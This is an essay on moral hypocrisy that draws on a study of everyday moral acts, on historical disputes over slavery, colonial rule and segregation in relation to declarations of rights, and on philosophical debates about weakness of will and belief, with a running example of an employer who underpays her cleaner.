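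Participants sent 13,240 responses, and 29 per cent of them mentioned at least one morally good or bad event. Good and bad events were about equally common, but people reported doing more good deeds than bad ones and hearing about more bad deeds than good ones. Religious and non-religious participants did not differ in how often they reported doing right or wrong. In this respect religious people resemble the ethicists, who might also expect to hear more than most people about how to behave.

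The difference between what people report doing and what they hear about others does not show that they flatter themselves. Wrongdoing is more likely than good behaviour to become gossip or news, so people hear about more thefts than returned wallets. People may also fail to notice their own faults, or be unwilling to report them even in an anonymous survey. Hofmann's team had no account of the same hour from anyone else who was there, so they couldn't tell how much each of these contributed.

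The team also found that people who had reported doing something good were more likely than usual to report a bad act later that day, and less likely to report another good one, as moral licensing predicts. People who had benefited from someone else's good deed were more likely than usual to do one themselves later that day, which the researchers call moral contagion.

Licensing has largely disappeared from laboratory experiments in which nobody watches the participants, so a finding from ordinary life would be valuable. But no one assigned the good deeds at random. A person who helps a colleague in the morning may be tired and short-tempered by the afternoon, or may have used up the day's only obvious chance to help. Someone who has just reported a kindness may also leave out the next one because it seems too small. Contagion has a similar problem, because a day spent with generous friends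 offers more chances both to receive help and to give it. An experiment would have to vary the first deed, which was not possible with phone signals.

The method is also limited as a measure of the gap between principle and practice, because participants report doing something immoral only when they recognise that the act fell short of their standards. It can therefore detect weakness of will but not self-exemption. If Ruth's phone had buzzed just after she paid her cleaner $10, and she had thought the wage was fair, she would have reported no immoral act of her own.

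## Historical cases of rights declared and withheld

People who see no fault in what they do will not report one to a researcher, but their opponents may point it out and make them answer. When a government declares that everyone has certain rights but withholds them from some people, the dispute can last for decades. Pamphlets, speeches and private letters from these disputes show which excuses people gave and what they did when the excuses stopped working.

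The two cases here are American slavery after the Declaration of Independence, and colonial rule and segregation at the time of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Both are famous because the conflict between principle and practice was so plain and the people involved wrote so much about it. They can't show how often societies break their own principles, because there is little written record of cases where nobody objected.

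### Jefferson's draft

In the Declaration of Independence of July 1776, the American colonies' congress stated that all men are created equal and have unalienable rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Thomas Jefferson, the Virginia planter who drafted it, enslaved more than 610 people during his life, according to *Slavery FAQs*, a page by Monticello, the museum at his home. He inherited about 175 of them and bought fewer than 20, and most of the rest were born into slavery as his property. He sold more than 110, gave 85 to relatives and freed ten, all from one family. In 1820 he remarked that a woman who had a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm, because her children added to his capital.

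Jefferson attacked the slave trade in his *Draft of the Declaration of Independence*. He accused King George III of violating the "most sacred rights of life and liberty" of Africans who had never offended him, and of protecting a market where "MEN should be bought and sold". Jefferson wrote that Congress removed the passage to please South Carolina and Georgia, which wanted to keep importing slaves. He believed the passage also made some northerners uncomfortable, because their merchants had carried many of the captives.

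The deleted passage was itself inconsistent. Jefferson blamed the king for a trade in which colonists had been the buyers. The royal governor of Virginia had recently offered freedom to enslaved people who left rebel masters and fought for Britain, and Jefferson accused the king of encouraging enslaved people to take up arms and win back their liberty. Yet a few paragraphs earlier, he had written that people under despotism have a right and a duty to throw it off.

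### Johnson's question

The English writer Samuel Johnson pointed out the conflict a year before the Declaration. Lord North's government had asked him for a forceful reply to the colonists' complaints about taxation, according to Harvard Library's *Later Johnson*. In that reply, *Taxation No Tyranny*, Johnson asked why "we hear the loudest yelps for liberty among the drivers of negroes".

Johnson's line answered a particular claim, though it sounds like a simple *tu quoque*. Some writers had warned that if Britain subdued the Americans, the English would lose their liberty too. Johnson replied that slavery can hardly be so contagious if the people who live closest to it shout loudest for freedom. He did not reject the colonists' claim to life, liberty and property, writing that "they claim but what is claimed by other men". He denied only that this freed them from Parliament's taxes.

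To show where the American colonists' argument led, Samuel Johnson invented a congress at Truro that declares Cornwall independent of England on the same grounds. A colonist could reply that Cornwall, unlike Massachusetts, elected members of Parliament, which is a relevant difference. Johnson anticipated this reply and had his Cornishmen renounce their seats.

Johnson fiercely opposed slavery, so the jibe was probably sincere as well as useful to the government he was writing for. He also mentioned a proposal to free the slaves, which he said lovers of liberty could only commend, and to give them guns and farm tools. His question showed that the colonists were inconsistent, but it did not show that their principle was false.

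### The excuses, and whether they cite a relevant difference

In January 1773 Patrick Henry, a Virginia politician who became one of the Revolution's most famous orators, thanked the Quaker abolitionist Robert Pleasants for a book against the slave trade. In the letter, *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, he admitted that he owned slaves he had bought himself. He said he was "drawn along" by the inconvenience of living without them, and added, "I will not, I cannot justify it." This is weakness of will, and hardly self-exemption, since he offered no relevant difference to excuse himself and condemned himself along with everyone else. He owned slaves until he died in 1799.

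Jefferson's complaint against the king suggests that Virginians had inherited a system others began. Inheritance explains how Jefferson came to hold 175 people, but it does not justify keeping them, still less selling any.

Other excuses cited differences between the races. In *Excerpt from Notes on the State of Virginia Query XIV*, Jefferson suggested, "as a suspicion only", that Black people were inferior in body and mind. Even if this had been true, it would not have justified owning them. Jefferson himself wrote to the French priest Henri Grégoire in 1809 that talent is no measure of rights, since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him the master of other people. In the *Notes* he used the supposed inferiority mainly to argue that freed people should leave Virginia. The same passage describes a plan to free everyone born after a certain date, educate them at public expense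 and settle them elsewhere as an independent people.

Some of his contemporaries used the claim more carelessly. In *To the Printer* (1790), Pleasants complained of newspaper writers who called Black people an inferior species and opposed their freedom without trying to justify slavery.

Jefferson's next excuse was that the people he enslaved needed him. In 1814 Edward Coles, a young Virginian who had inherited 17 people and hated slavery, wrote to him about emancipation. *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Coles* advised slaveholders to feed and clothe their slaves well, protect them, ask only for as much labour as free people do voluntarily, and not "abdicate them". Elsewhere Jefferson compared freeing slaves to abandoning children. An inability to look after oneself would be a relevant difference, since small children need guardians. But a guardian may not live off a child's labour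 or sell the child when money is short, and Jefferson did both to the people he enslaved.

In the same letter, Jefferson regretted that young people had not shown a love of liberty "beyond their own share of it". Coles replied, in *Letter from Edward Coles to Thomas Jefferson*, that he would have to leave Virginia and free his slaves despite Jefferson's advice. *Jefferson rejected even voluntary emancipation* (John Q, 2022) recounts that Coles then took them to Illinois and freed them.

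The appeal to danger is the most serious excuse. In the *Notes*, Jefferson predicted that white prejudice and Black memories of injury would lead to a war in which one race destroyed the other. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Holmes* (1820), he wrote that slaveholders had "the wolf by the ear" and could neither hold him nor safely let him go, with justice in one scale and self-preservation in the other. Danger to life is morally relevant, and a reasonable person on either side could accept it as a consideration.

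However, the danger Jefferson described was a reason for his proposal to free people gradually and settle them elsewhere, not for selling 71 enslaved people in three sales in the 1780s and 1790s. It also didn't apply to a master who was willing to move, like Coles. Virginia made freeing people harder in 1806 by requiring those freed to leave the state within a year, but for more than twenty years before that, masters could free people who then stayed.

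Jefferson applied something like the role-reversal test to slavery. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he wrote that just laws "must give a reciprocation of right", and wondered whether a slave might justifiably take a little from a master who had taken everything from him. In a later chapter, he wrote that he trembled for his country because God is just and masters and slaves might one day change places. In such a contest, he wrote, "the Almighty has no attribute which can take side with us". He compared his principles with his conduct and found himself in the wrong, but continued to hold slaves.

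### Keeping the principle or keeping the practice

Someone who notices that a principle and a practice conflict can give up either one, and Americans did both.

On 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, gave the speech *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?* to a mostly white audience in Rochester, New York. He praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence and asked whether they were "extended to us". He said that Independence Day reveals to a slave, more than any other day, "the gross injustice and cruelty" of his treatment. Douglass read the Constitution as a charter of liberty, though many of his fellow abolitionists regarded it as a bargain with slaveholders.

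Douglass also refused to argue that a slave is a man, because slaveholders had already conceded it. He said that Virginia would execute a Black man for 72 crimes, but a white man for only two of them. Since people don't hold animals responsible for breaking the law, a state that hanged slaves for their crimes had admitted that they could reason and choose, and it could not consistently deny this when they asked for liberty.

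Abolitionists also used the founders' confessions. In 1853, eighty years after Henry wrote to Pleasants, the antislavery newspaper *The Liberator* reprinted part of his letter, as The Liberator Files' *Opinions of Constitutional Fathers* shows.

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, avoided the inconsistency by rejecting the principle of equality instead of slavery. In June 1848, as the Senate debated whether to keep slavery out of the Oregon territory, his *Speech on the Oregon Bill* traced the country's troubles to the belief that "all men are born free and equal", which he called "the most false and dangerous of all political errors". He argued that liberty was a reward a people had to earn, and that the colonists had never needed the claim about equality, since Britain's violations of their rights were reason enough to separate.

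In his *Cornerstone Speech* of March 1861, Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, called the founders' ideas "fundamentally wrong" because they assumed that the races were equal. The Confederate government rested on the opposite idea. The surviving text of the speech is a newspaper reporter's account.

Calhoun and Stephens were more consistent than Jefferson, and their position was worse. The role-reversal test doesn't easily refute it, since Calhoun could reply that if he belonged to a people unfit for liberty, he would deserve none. He might be what Hare called a fanatic, or he might have held a convenient false belief about Black people that he would keep even when imagining himself in their place. Douglass's point about the criminal law was a better answer to him than an accusation of hypocrisy, because it was evidence against that belief.

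Lincoln saw a practical advantage in the founders' inconsistency. In an 1859 letter, he praised Jefferson for including an "abstract truth" in a document about one people's independence, where it would be "a rebuke and a stumbling-block" to later tyrants. Douglass could not have quoted the Declaration against slavery if it had instead stated Calhoun's principle that people are not created equal.

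### The Universal Declaration and the colonies

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. Several of the states that voted for it ruled colonies whose inhabitants could not vote for their own government, a right everyone has under Article 21.

During the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Yugoslavia pressed for a separate article on colonies. Britain objected to singling them out, and the UN General Assembly instead added a sentence to Article 2 that forbids distinctions based on the status of a person's country, "whether it be independent, trust, non-self-governing" or otherwise limited in sovereignty. In *Human Rights and the End of Empire* (2001), the legal historian Brian Simpson describes how British colonial officials privately worried that the Declaration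 would embarrass them, because the law in many colonies fell well short of it.

Since the Declaration was not legally binding, colonial powers risked little by voting for it. They were more careful with treaties. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 covered a colony only if the governing state chose to extend it there, and even then it applied with regard to "local requirements". Britain extended it to 42 territories in 1953. The convention already let any state suspend some rights in an emergency, so the clause on colonies gave governments a freedom in their colonies that they did not have at home.

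When the United Nations debated its own binding human rights treaty in 1950, Belgium's delegate argued that such rules presupposed a high degree of civilisation and could damage societies that had not reached it. Jefferson had similarly argued that freeing slaves was like abandoning children. Nazi Germany, which also ranked peoples as more or less advanced, had occupied Belgium for four years, and few Belgians would have accepted its ranking as a reason to do without rights.

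The abstentions came from South Africa, Saudi Arabia and six communist states. Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion. The Soviet Union and its allies complained that the text did too little to oppose fascism and protect national sovereignty. South Africa, whose voters had elected a government committed to apartheid that May, said that the Declaration went far beyond generally accepted rights. Like Calhoun, South Africa declined to endorse a principle it had no intention of following. Votes for the Declaration therefore measure what governments were willing to profess, much as surveys of support for human rights do for individuals.

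### An appeal to the world

The United States voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, while southern states enforced racial segregation and kept most of their Black citizens from voting. Fourteen months earlier, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's leading civil rights organisation, had taken the matter to the United Nations. The NAACP judged American conduct by the UN Charter of 1945, in which member states pledged to promote human rights "without distinction as to race".

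The historian and sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois edited *An Appeal to the World* (1947), a book-length petition on the legal and social position of Black Americans. According to the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History*, it covered lynching, segregation, and inequalities in education, housing, health care and voting rights. In his introduction, Du Bois accused the British and American governments of professing democracy "with one hand" while denying it to millions "with the other". He wrote that this persuaded no one of their sincerity, "least of all themselves". He made similar charges against South Africa, Belgium and Australia.

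The United Nations had already dismissed an earlier petition, saying it had no authority over American domestic affairs and could accept petitions only from states, as Milestone Documents' *An Appeal to the World* relates. John Humphrey, who directed the UN's human rights division, agreed to receive the NAACP's petition on 23 October 1947. The ACLU's *W.E.B. Du Bois’s Historic U.N. Petition Continues to Inspire Human Rights Advocacy* reports that the State Department and the UN resisted the NAACP's plan for a media event and limited the presentation to a small meeting.

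Eleanor Roosevelt sat on the NAACP's board, belonged to the American delegation and chaired the commission drafting the Universal Declaration. She declined to attend the presentation of the NAACP's petition to the UN, saying that a member of the delegation could not support such a petition. People's World's *NAACP sends "Appeal to the World" to the UN* reports that the delegation refused to introduce it, and the same publication's *NAACP appeals to UN on denial of voting rights* reports that the delegation lobbied against other countries' attempts to raise it. The Soviet Union asked the Commission on Human Rights to investigate, and the commission refused. People's World has its roots in the American Communist Party and so had reason to stress the American obstruction, but Roosevelt's own refusal is consistent with its account.

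The official excuse was that segregation was a domestic matter, and the Charter does bar the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. That rule applies to every state, and the UN Commission on Human Rights had decided early in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints against any country. But in 1949 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution about the trials of church leaders in Hungary and Bulgaria. American diplomats could cite a relevant difference, because both countries had promised in their peace treaties to respect human rights. A critic could reply that the United States had made a similar, though vaguer, promise when it signed the Charter.

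The Soviet Union ran a vast system of labour camps while it championed the petition. Like Johnson's government in 1775, it had much to gain from the accusation, but both accusations were true.

### Myrdal's reading and Mills's reading

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal studied race in the United States at the invitation of the Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation, and published *An American Dilemma* in 1944. He argued that Americans of every class and region sincerely held an "American Creed" of liberty, equality and fair opportunity, but that in white Americans' minds it conflicted with local interests, jealousies and prejudices. White Americans believed in Black inferiority, he argued, partly because the belief hid this conflict from them. Myrdal expected the creed to gain ground as education and evidence weakened such beliefs.

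The philosopher Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that the gap between principle and practice in such cases was much smaller than it seems. European philosophers had imagined society as an agreement among free and equal persons. Mills argued that the real agreement was among white people, who treated everyone else as "subpersons", so that slavery and colonial rule were part of the principle as its holders understood it. It is as if someone had always said that no one should exploit a worker, but had never thought of a cleaner as a worker.

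Admissions, awkward excuses and evasive language would support Myrdal's reading, because people have no need to excuse breaking a rule they think does not apply. Mills's reading would gain support from people who proclaimed universal rights while excluding a race and saw nothing to explain.

Henry's letter is the best single document supporting Myrdal's argument. Jefferson's deleted passage also supports it, since he called the enslaved "MEN" and said that they had sacred rights. The Constitution does too, because it uses "other persons" to mean slaves, as Du Bois pointed out. *Alexander Stephens and the Cornerstone Speech* (Emerging Civil War, 2019) quotes even Stephens conceding that Jefferson's generation had thought slavery "wrong in principle, socially, morally, and politically". Stephens had no wish to help abolitionists, but it suited him to make the contrast with his new government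 as sharp as possible.

Two other pieces of evidence favour Mills. In 1784 and 1785 more than a thousand Virginians signed petitions against emancipation, arguing that they had fought the Revolution to secure their property, including slaves. They seem to have felt no conflict between liberty and slavery. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that it was "too clear for dispute" that the Declaration had never included enslaved Africans. He reasoned that otherwise the conduct of the men who framed it would have been flagrantly inconsistent with their principles. Taney's argument is poor evidence about 1776, because he assumed that great men could not be so inconsistent, and Henry had admitted that he was.

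The Virginia Declaration of Rights supports both readings. In 1776 its drafters proposed to say that all men are by nature equally free. A delegate objected that this might encourage slaves to rebel, and the convention limited the clause to men who "enter into a state of society", which it understood to exclude slaves. The amended text contains the exclusion Mills describes. But the convention would not have needed to amend it if everyone had already understood "all men" to mean white men.

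The colonial documents are also mixed evidence for Mills's view. The Belgian delegate made rights depend on civilisation, as Mills would expect. The British officials who feared embarrassment understood that the Declaration covered the colonies, which counts against Mills. But their worry doesn't show that they sincerely held the Declaration's principles, since they may only have minded being caught.

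Henry and the petitioners probably understood the principle differently, so each reading may be true of some slaveholders. We can't tell from the letters how many fit each reading, because those that historians quote come largely from educated men, often writing to people they might have wanted to impress. Henry was answering an abolitionist, and Jefferson wrote the *Notes* in reply to a French diplomat's questions. Letters between ordinary slaveholders who had nobody to impress would be better evidence. A defender of Mills could also say that conduct reveals more than letters do, and that a man who frees ten people out of more than 610 has shown what his principle was. Whether that is right depends on what it takes to believe a principle, which philosophers dispute.

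### Whether the inconsistency brought about reform

Myrdal expected people to bring their practice into line with their creed. Massachusetts provides the best evidence that this can happen. Its constitution of 1780 contained the phrase that Calhoun would later attack. In 1783 the state's chief justice, William Cushing, told a jury that slavery was incompatible with the constitution, and the census of 1790 recorded no slaves there. But Massachusetts had few slaves to begin with. In South Carolina, where slaves made up more than two-fifths of the population in 1790, the Declaration's similar words had no such effect. The comparison suggests that people act on a principle more readily when they have less to lose by it, though the two states differed in too many other ways to prove this.

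Nationally, slavery ended through a civil war that Lincoln's government at first fought to preserve the Union. The long argument over the Declaration may have swayed northern voters, but it may also have hardened southern leaders, who by 1861 had an alternative principle.

The end of segregation is no easier to explain. Within a week of the NAACP's petition, President Truman's civil rights committee published a report calling for an end to segregation, partly because discrimination damaged the country's reputation abroad. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court, in the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education*, that racial discrimination supplied material for Communist propaganda. American officials clearly cared that others had noticed the gap, but wanting to look good to allies and rivals is different from wanting to be consistent. Black voters in northern cities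 and the NAACP's lawsuits were also pushing for change, and historians can't isolate the effect of each pressure. Du Bois had addressed his appeal to the "Peoples of the World", so he evidently thought that pressure from abroad would achieve more than the American conscience alone.

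## Philosophical arguments on whether people believe the principles they break

Hare thought that the surest way to learn someone's moral principles was to study what the person did. If he was right, Jefferson, who freed very few of the people he enslaved, did not believe that everyone has a right to liberty, and Ruth does not believe that no one should exploit a worker. There would then be no inconsistency to explain, because a gap between principle and practice requires a principle that the person really holds. Ruth would only be saying things she doesn't believe. Going by words alone is no better, because anyone could then hold any principle just by announcing it.

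### Hare's argument that people do what they think they ought

Hare set out his argument in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and defended it in *Freedom and Reason*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reasons for thinking that a sincere "ought" entails a command to oneself:

1. People make judgments such as "I ought to pay $15" in order to guide what they do.
2. The judgment can guide Ruth only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
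3. No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command to herself does, such as "Let me pay $15."

Hare also held that people who sincerely accept such a command obey it if they are able to. On Friday Ruth has the $15 in her purse but hands over $10, so by his account she does not judge that she ought to pay $15. Hare meant this as a point of logic, not a likely guess from the evidence.

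Hare explained apparent exceptions in two ways. Some people cannot do what they think they ought to do. His example was Medea, who kills her children in the Greek myth and whom he took to be helpless against her own emotions. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. If Ruth says "I know I ought to pay more" in this sense, she means only that most people would say she ought to, and she is not making that judgment herself.

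Both things happen, but Ruth is not in Medea's state when she counts out two $5 notes, and she may well be expressing her own view when she says she ought to pay more. Hare also gave no test for telling a person who cannot resist a temptation from one who does not want to resist it enough. Without one, his defenders can attribute any apparent counterexample to inability, so no case could ever count against the theory.

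The hardest part of Hare's view to accept is that sincerely accepting a moral principle always leads to acting on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, everyone's first objection is that "I ought to" does not entail "I will". Hare replied that we want an explanation when a man thinks one act is the best but does another, though not when he thinks one stone is the roundest in the area but picks up another. He concluded that anyone who denies his view must treat the two cases alike. But a link between judgment and action can be close enough to make exceptions puzzling without ruling them out.

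Hare softened his view in a 1992 article, accepting that different things go wrong in different cases and that some may involve something like Plato's divided soul, in which a person can knowingly contradict himself. If Ruth might be divided in this way, a single $10 payment no longer proves that she lacks the principle.

### Davidson's distinction between two judgments

Davidson wanted to keep the close link and still allow for weakness of will. In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) he began with two principles that he found very plausible:

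- If a person wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more, if she does either intentionally.
- If a person judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.

Together they seem to imply that nobody intentionally does what she judges to be worse. Yet Davidson was certain that people do.

Davidson's solution depends on what kind of judgment the weak-willed person makes. Ruth may judge that a wage of $15 is better in light of her principle, and that $10 is better in light of the holiday she is saving for. These judgments are conditional, since each is relative to some consideration. They don't contradict each other, and neither settles which wage is better. Ruth then weighs everything she thinks relevant and judges that, in light of all of it, $15 is better. This judgment is still conditional. She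 reaches what Davidson called an all-out judgment only if she concludes simply that $15 is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Ruth to a detective who sees that the evidence on balance points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that he is guilty. Davidson's second principle covers only all-out judgments. Ruth can therefore judge that paying $15 is better, all things considered, and intentionally pay $10 without violating either principle.

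Ruth also goes further than the detective, because Davidson's weak-willed person reaches an all-out judgment in favour of what she does, as the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explain. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how a person can draw that judgment from only some of the considerations. Ruth thinks of the holiday, concludes that $10 is better, and pays it. She has not contradicted herself, but Davidson thought her irrational because she breaks what he called the principle of continence, which is to do what you judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available to you.

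On this account, Ruth does hold her moral principle, since it figured in her deliberation and even prevailed there. Her conduct shows only which all-out judgment she reached on Friday.

Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, objected with the case of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have drawn the all-out conclusion that Davidson says he cannot have drawn. Ruth could say something similar: "I should be paying you $15. Here's $10." Davidson was willing to reword his two principles, so he did not entirely rule out such cases. But he explained weakness of will by saying that the weak-willed person never reaches the all-out conclusion, and that explanation does not seem to fit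 people like Sam.

His account also fits a single lapse better than a repeated one. Someone who overlooks her best reasons one Friday has made a mistake, but if she does so every Friday for two years, the judgment she acts on starts to look like her settled opinion about wages.

### How much motivation a moral judgment requires

Most philosophers who think moral judgment and action are linked now defend internalism, a weaker claim than Hare's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), internalists hold that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgment must be motivated, at least to some degree, to act on it. Other desires can outweigh this motive. Externalists reply that moral judgments usually motivate people but need not, because the motive comes from a separate desire.

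Michael Smith defended a conditional version of internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, a person who believes she is morally required to do something either has some motivation to do it or is "practically irrational", for instance because she is depressed, apathetic or weak-willed.

Smith based his argument on how people's motives change when their moral judgments do. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic, until Thomson convinces her that it is permissible. If Jones is a good and strong-willed person, we expect her to stop protesting. An internalist can say that the new judgment itself gave her the new motive. An externalist, Smith argued, has to say that Jones wanted all along to do whatever is right, and that her change of opinion redirected this desire. Smith objected that a good person cares directly about things like fairness or a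 friend's welfare, and he called caring only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be, a "fetish".

Externalists reply that a person can want to do right and also care directly about her friend. David Copp suggested that a good person might be disposed to want whatever she comes to believe is right, without a general desire to do right producing that want. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, concluded that Smith's defence of his claim was unsuccessful. Sigrun Svavarsdottir accepted something close to the picture Smith rejected, but argued that the desire to be moral covers honesty, kindness and justice, and that a wish to help someone can begin with this desire and later persist without it.

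The externalists have the stronger case in this exchange, since both sides can explain the reliable connection that Jones's change of conduct shows. They also point to people who seem to make moral judgments without being moved by them at all. Internalists answer that such people don't understand moral words, don't mean them, or are irrational, but this assumes much of what is in dispute. Thirty years after his book, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still defended a necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation, but allowed that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had supposed. If so, "ought" may imply a motive when some people use it but not when others do.

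The dispute affects how much one may infer from Ruth's $10 payment. Hare would conclude that she does not accept the principle, unless she was unable to pay more. An internalist would conclude nothing from the payment alone, because she may have had a motive to pay $15 that other motives outweighed. The internalist would count only the complete absence of such a motive against her belief, meaning that she never considers paying more, feels no discomfort, and is not even relieved to find an excuse. On Smith's version of internalism, she might still believe the principle even then, but be practically irrational. An externalist would say that people can believe a principle without any motive to follow it, but that this is unusual, so a total lack of motive is still evidence against belief.

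Breaking a principle is weaker evidence of insincerity when sincere people often break it too. Suppose 100 employers say that no one should exploit a worker, and 80 of them mean it. If 30 per cent of the sincere employers and 90 per cent of the insincere ones underpay their workers, then 24 of the 42 who underpay (57 per cent) are sincere. If only 5 per cent of the sincere employers underpaid, 4 of the 22 who did (18 per cent) would be sincere. Hare in effect assumed that no sincere employer who is able to pay workers properly would underpay them.

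Nobody knows how often people break principles they sincerely hold, and analysing the word "ought" will not reveal it. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (2025) argues that earlier psychological theories have not accounted for when a particular belief influences behaviour. To find out how often employers who sincerely believe in fair pay underpay their workers, a researcher also has to judge their sincerity by something other than what they pay.

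### In-between belief and alief

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel rejects the assumption, shared by the arguments so far, that Ruth either believes her principle or does not. He thinks of a belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, feel and reason in certain ways. In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so and warn other skaters, but will also skate carefully, shudder, and imagine falling through. A person can have some of these dispositions and lack others.

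Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence, is convinced that all races are equally intelligent, and argues for this sincerely and often. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class. A good essay from one of them surprises her more than it should, and her expectations affect her grading. She may know all this and try to correct it. Schwitzgebel says it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. He compares her with a woman who is scrupulously honest about everything except her dating life. Whether we call that woman honest depends on why someone is asking, and a careful answer describes when she lies. Likewise, a debating partner may safely say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent, while a black student deciding whether to take her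 class has reason to say that she does not.

Other philosophers argue that Juliet has a definite belief. Tamar Gendler holds that she believes in equality, because belief is what responds to evidence and argument. Her other reactions come from what Gendler calls alief, a set of automatic and habitual responses that can conflict with belief. In one of Gendler's examples, a man on a glass floor high above the ground trembles although he believes the floor will hold him.

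Schwitzgebel agrees about the man on the glass floor, whose reactions depart from his belief in only one narrow respect, but denies that the same division works for Juliet. Habits often respond to evidence. A person who starts using a new car park, for example, soon turns towards it without thinking. Considered opinions often don't respond to evidence, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up their belief in racial equality if good evidence against it appeared.

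David Hunter argued that people like Juliet really hold the belief they disown. Schwitzgebel admits he would choose this answer if forced to, since it fits most of her daily behaviour, but it leaves out everything she would say and conclude on reflection. Darrell Rowbottom proposed that a person's confidence shifts with the situation, much as Lewis's fragments of belief come into use at different times. Schwitzgebel objects that Juliet can have both attitudes at once, for example when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends the shifting view against recent criticisms and describes two mechanisms that could cause such shifts.

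Alief explains little about Ruth, because trembling is involuntary and she counts out the money deliberately and keeps the difference. At most, alief might explain why cleaning does not feel to her like real work. In-between belief fits her better, although Juliet's belief is about a matter of fact and Ruth's is about what people ought to do. Schwitzgebel gives a closer example from his own life. He says that he values his family over his work, but he leaves home early, returns late, and takes more pleasure in his growing reputation than in his son's success at school. He answers "kind of" to the question of whether he really believes that family matters more.

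### A real belief with a weak hold on conduct

A philosopher could accept every fact about Juliet or Ruth and still say that the belief is complete and only its connection with action is faulty. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* uses "intellectualism" for the view that speech and conscious judgment determine what someone believes, so that people whose conduct conflicts with their words still believe what they say. Alfred Mele, who writes on self-control, explains the faulty connection by noting that the strength of a desire can be out of proportion to the value a person sees in its object, especially when the reward is close. This may apply to Ruth, who has the extra $5 in her hand on Friday while the cleaner's difficulties occur elsewhere.

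Schwitzgebel admits that part of this disagreement is about the word "belief". He thinks there are only better and worse ways of describing such cases, and he prefers a demanding use of the word for a practical reason. If sincere judgment were enough for belief, people could too easily conclude that they were free of racism because they had the right opinions. He defends the same approach in a later paper, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*.

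The two descriptions do lead to different expectations. Suppose Ruth sets up a bank transfer that automatically pays her cleaner $15 an hour. If she fully believed the principle and simply failed to pay accordingly, little else should need to change, and she should be glad the matter is settled. If she only half believed it, she will probably go on thinking the cleaner expensive and be surprised when he asks for holiday pay.

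### What would tell us about Ruth

The $10 alone cannot show whether Ruth is insincere, weak-willed or somewhere between believing and not believing. Her other reactions can help. The table gives the answers one would expect in each case:

| Question | Insincere | Weak-willed | Half-believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she feel guilty when nobody else knows? | No | Yes, on most Fridays | Only when something reminds her |
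| Does she hide the payment? | Yes, from people who would object | Often, out of shame | Sometimes; at other times she mentions it without embarrassment |
| Would she resent earning $10 for the same work? | Yes, as a loss | Yes, and she would see that she does the same | Yes, perhaps without thinking of her cleaner |
| Would she vote in a secret ballot for inspectors to enforce the minimum wage? | No, unless it suited her | Yes, even if they checked private homes | Yes for restaurants, less readily for homes |
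| Does she undervalue her cleaner in other ways? | Possibly | Not especially | Yes |

Hiding the payment is the least useful sign of whether Ruth believes the principle she broke. It shows that she knows other people would disapprove, but she would also know that if she used "ought" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report what other people's standards require.

Resentment is not much better evidence, because almost everyone minds being underpaid. It becomes informative when combined with her view of other people. If she would call her own employer an exploiter, condemns her neighbour for paying $10 and feels nothing about what she pays, she is exempting herself. Hare would say she has not accepted a universal principle at all. Schwitzgebel would say she has the dispositions of a believer except when she is the employer.

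Private guilt is good evidence against insincerity, since there is nobody to impress. But people can feel guilty about things they no longer think wrong, as someone from a strict religious family might when she first goes dancing. A clear admission adds to the evidence. According to *Moral Weakness, Self-Deception and Self-Knowledge*, the morally weak person believes that he is doing something he thinks he ought not to do. Ruth could therefore admit this to a friend she trusts if she were weak-willed, but would insist that $10 is fair if she were deceiving herself.

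In a secret ballot, no one sees whether she supports a rule that would cost her money. But one vote almost never decides an election, so she can vote for her principle at practically no cost. She might also vote against inspectors because she thinks cleaners would lose their jobs. A stricter test would be to offer her an agreement to sign that lets an agency collect $15 an hour from her from now on.

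The range of Ruth's reactions is the best guide to whether she is weak-willed or only half believes her principle. In a note on weakness of will, Schwitzgebel suggests looking at how many situations bring out the contrary behaviour, and whether it includes judgments as well as acts. If Ruth pays the cleaner $10 because she is short of money one spring, but thinks his work is worth $15 and tells him so, she is weak-willed. If she also underpays the gardener, takes an hour's unpaid overtime for granted and feels that people who clean houses don't need much, part of her outlook conflicts with her principle, however sincerely she states it.

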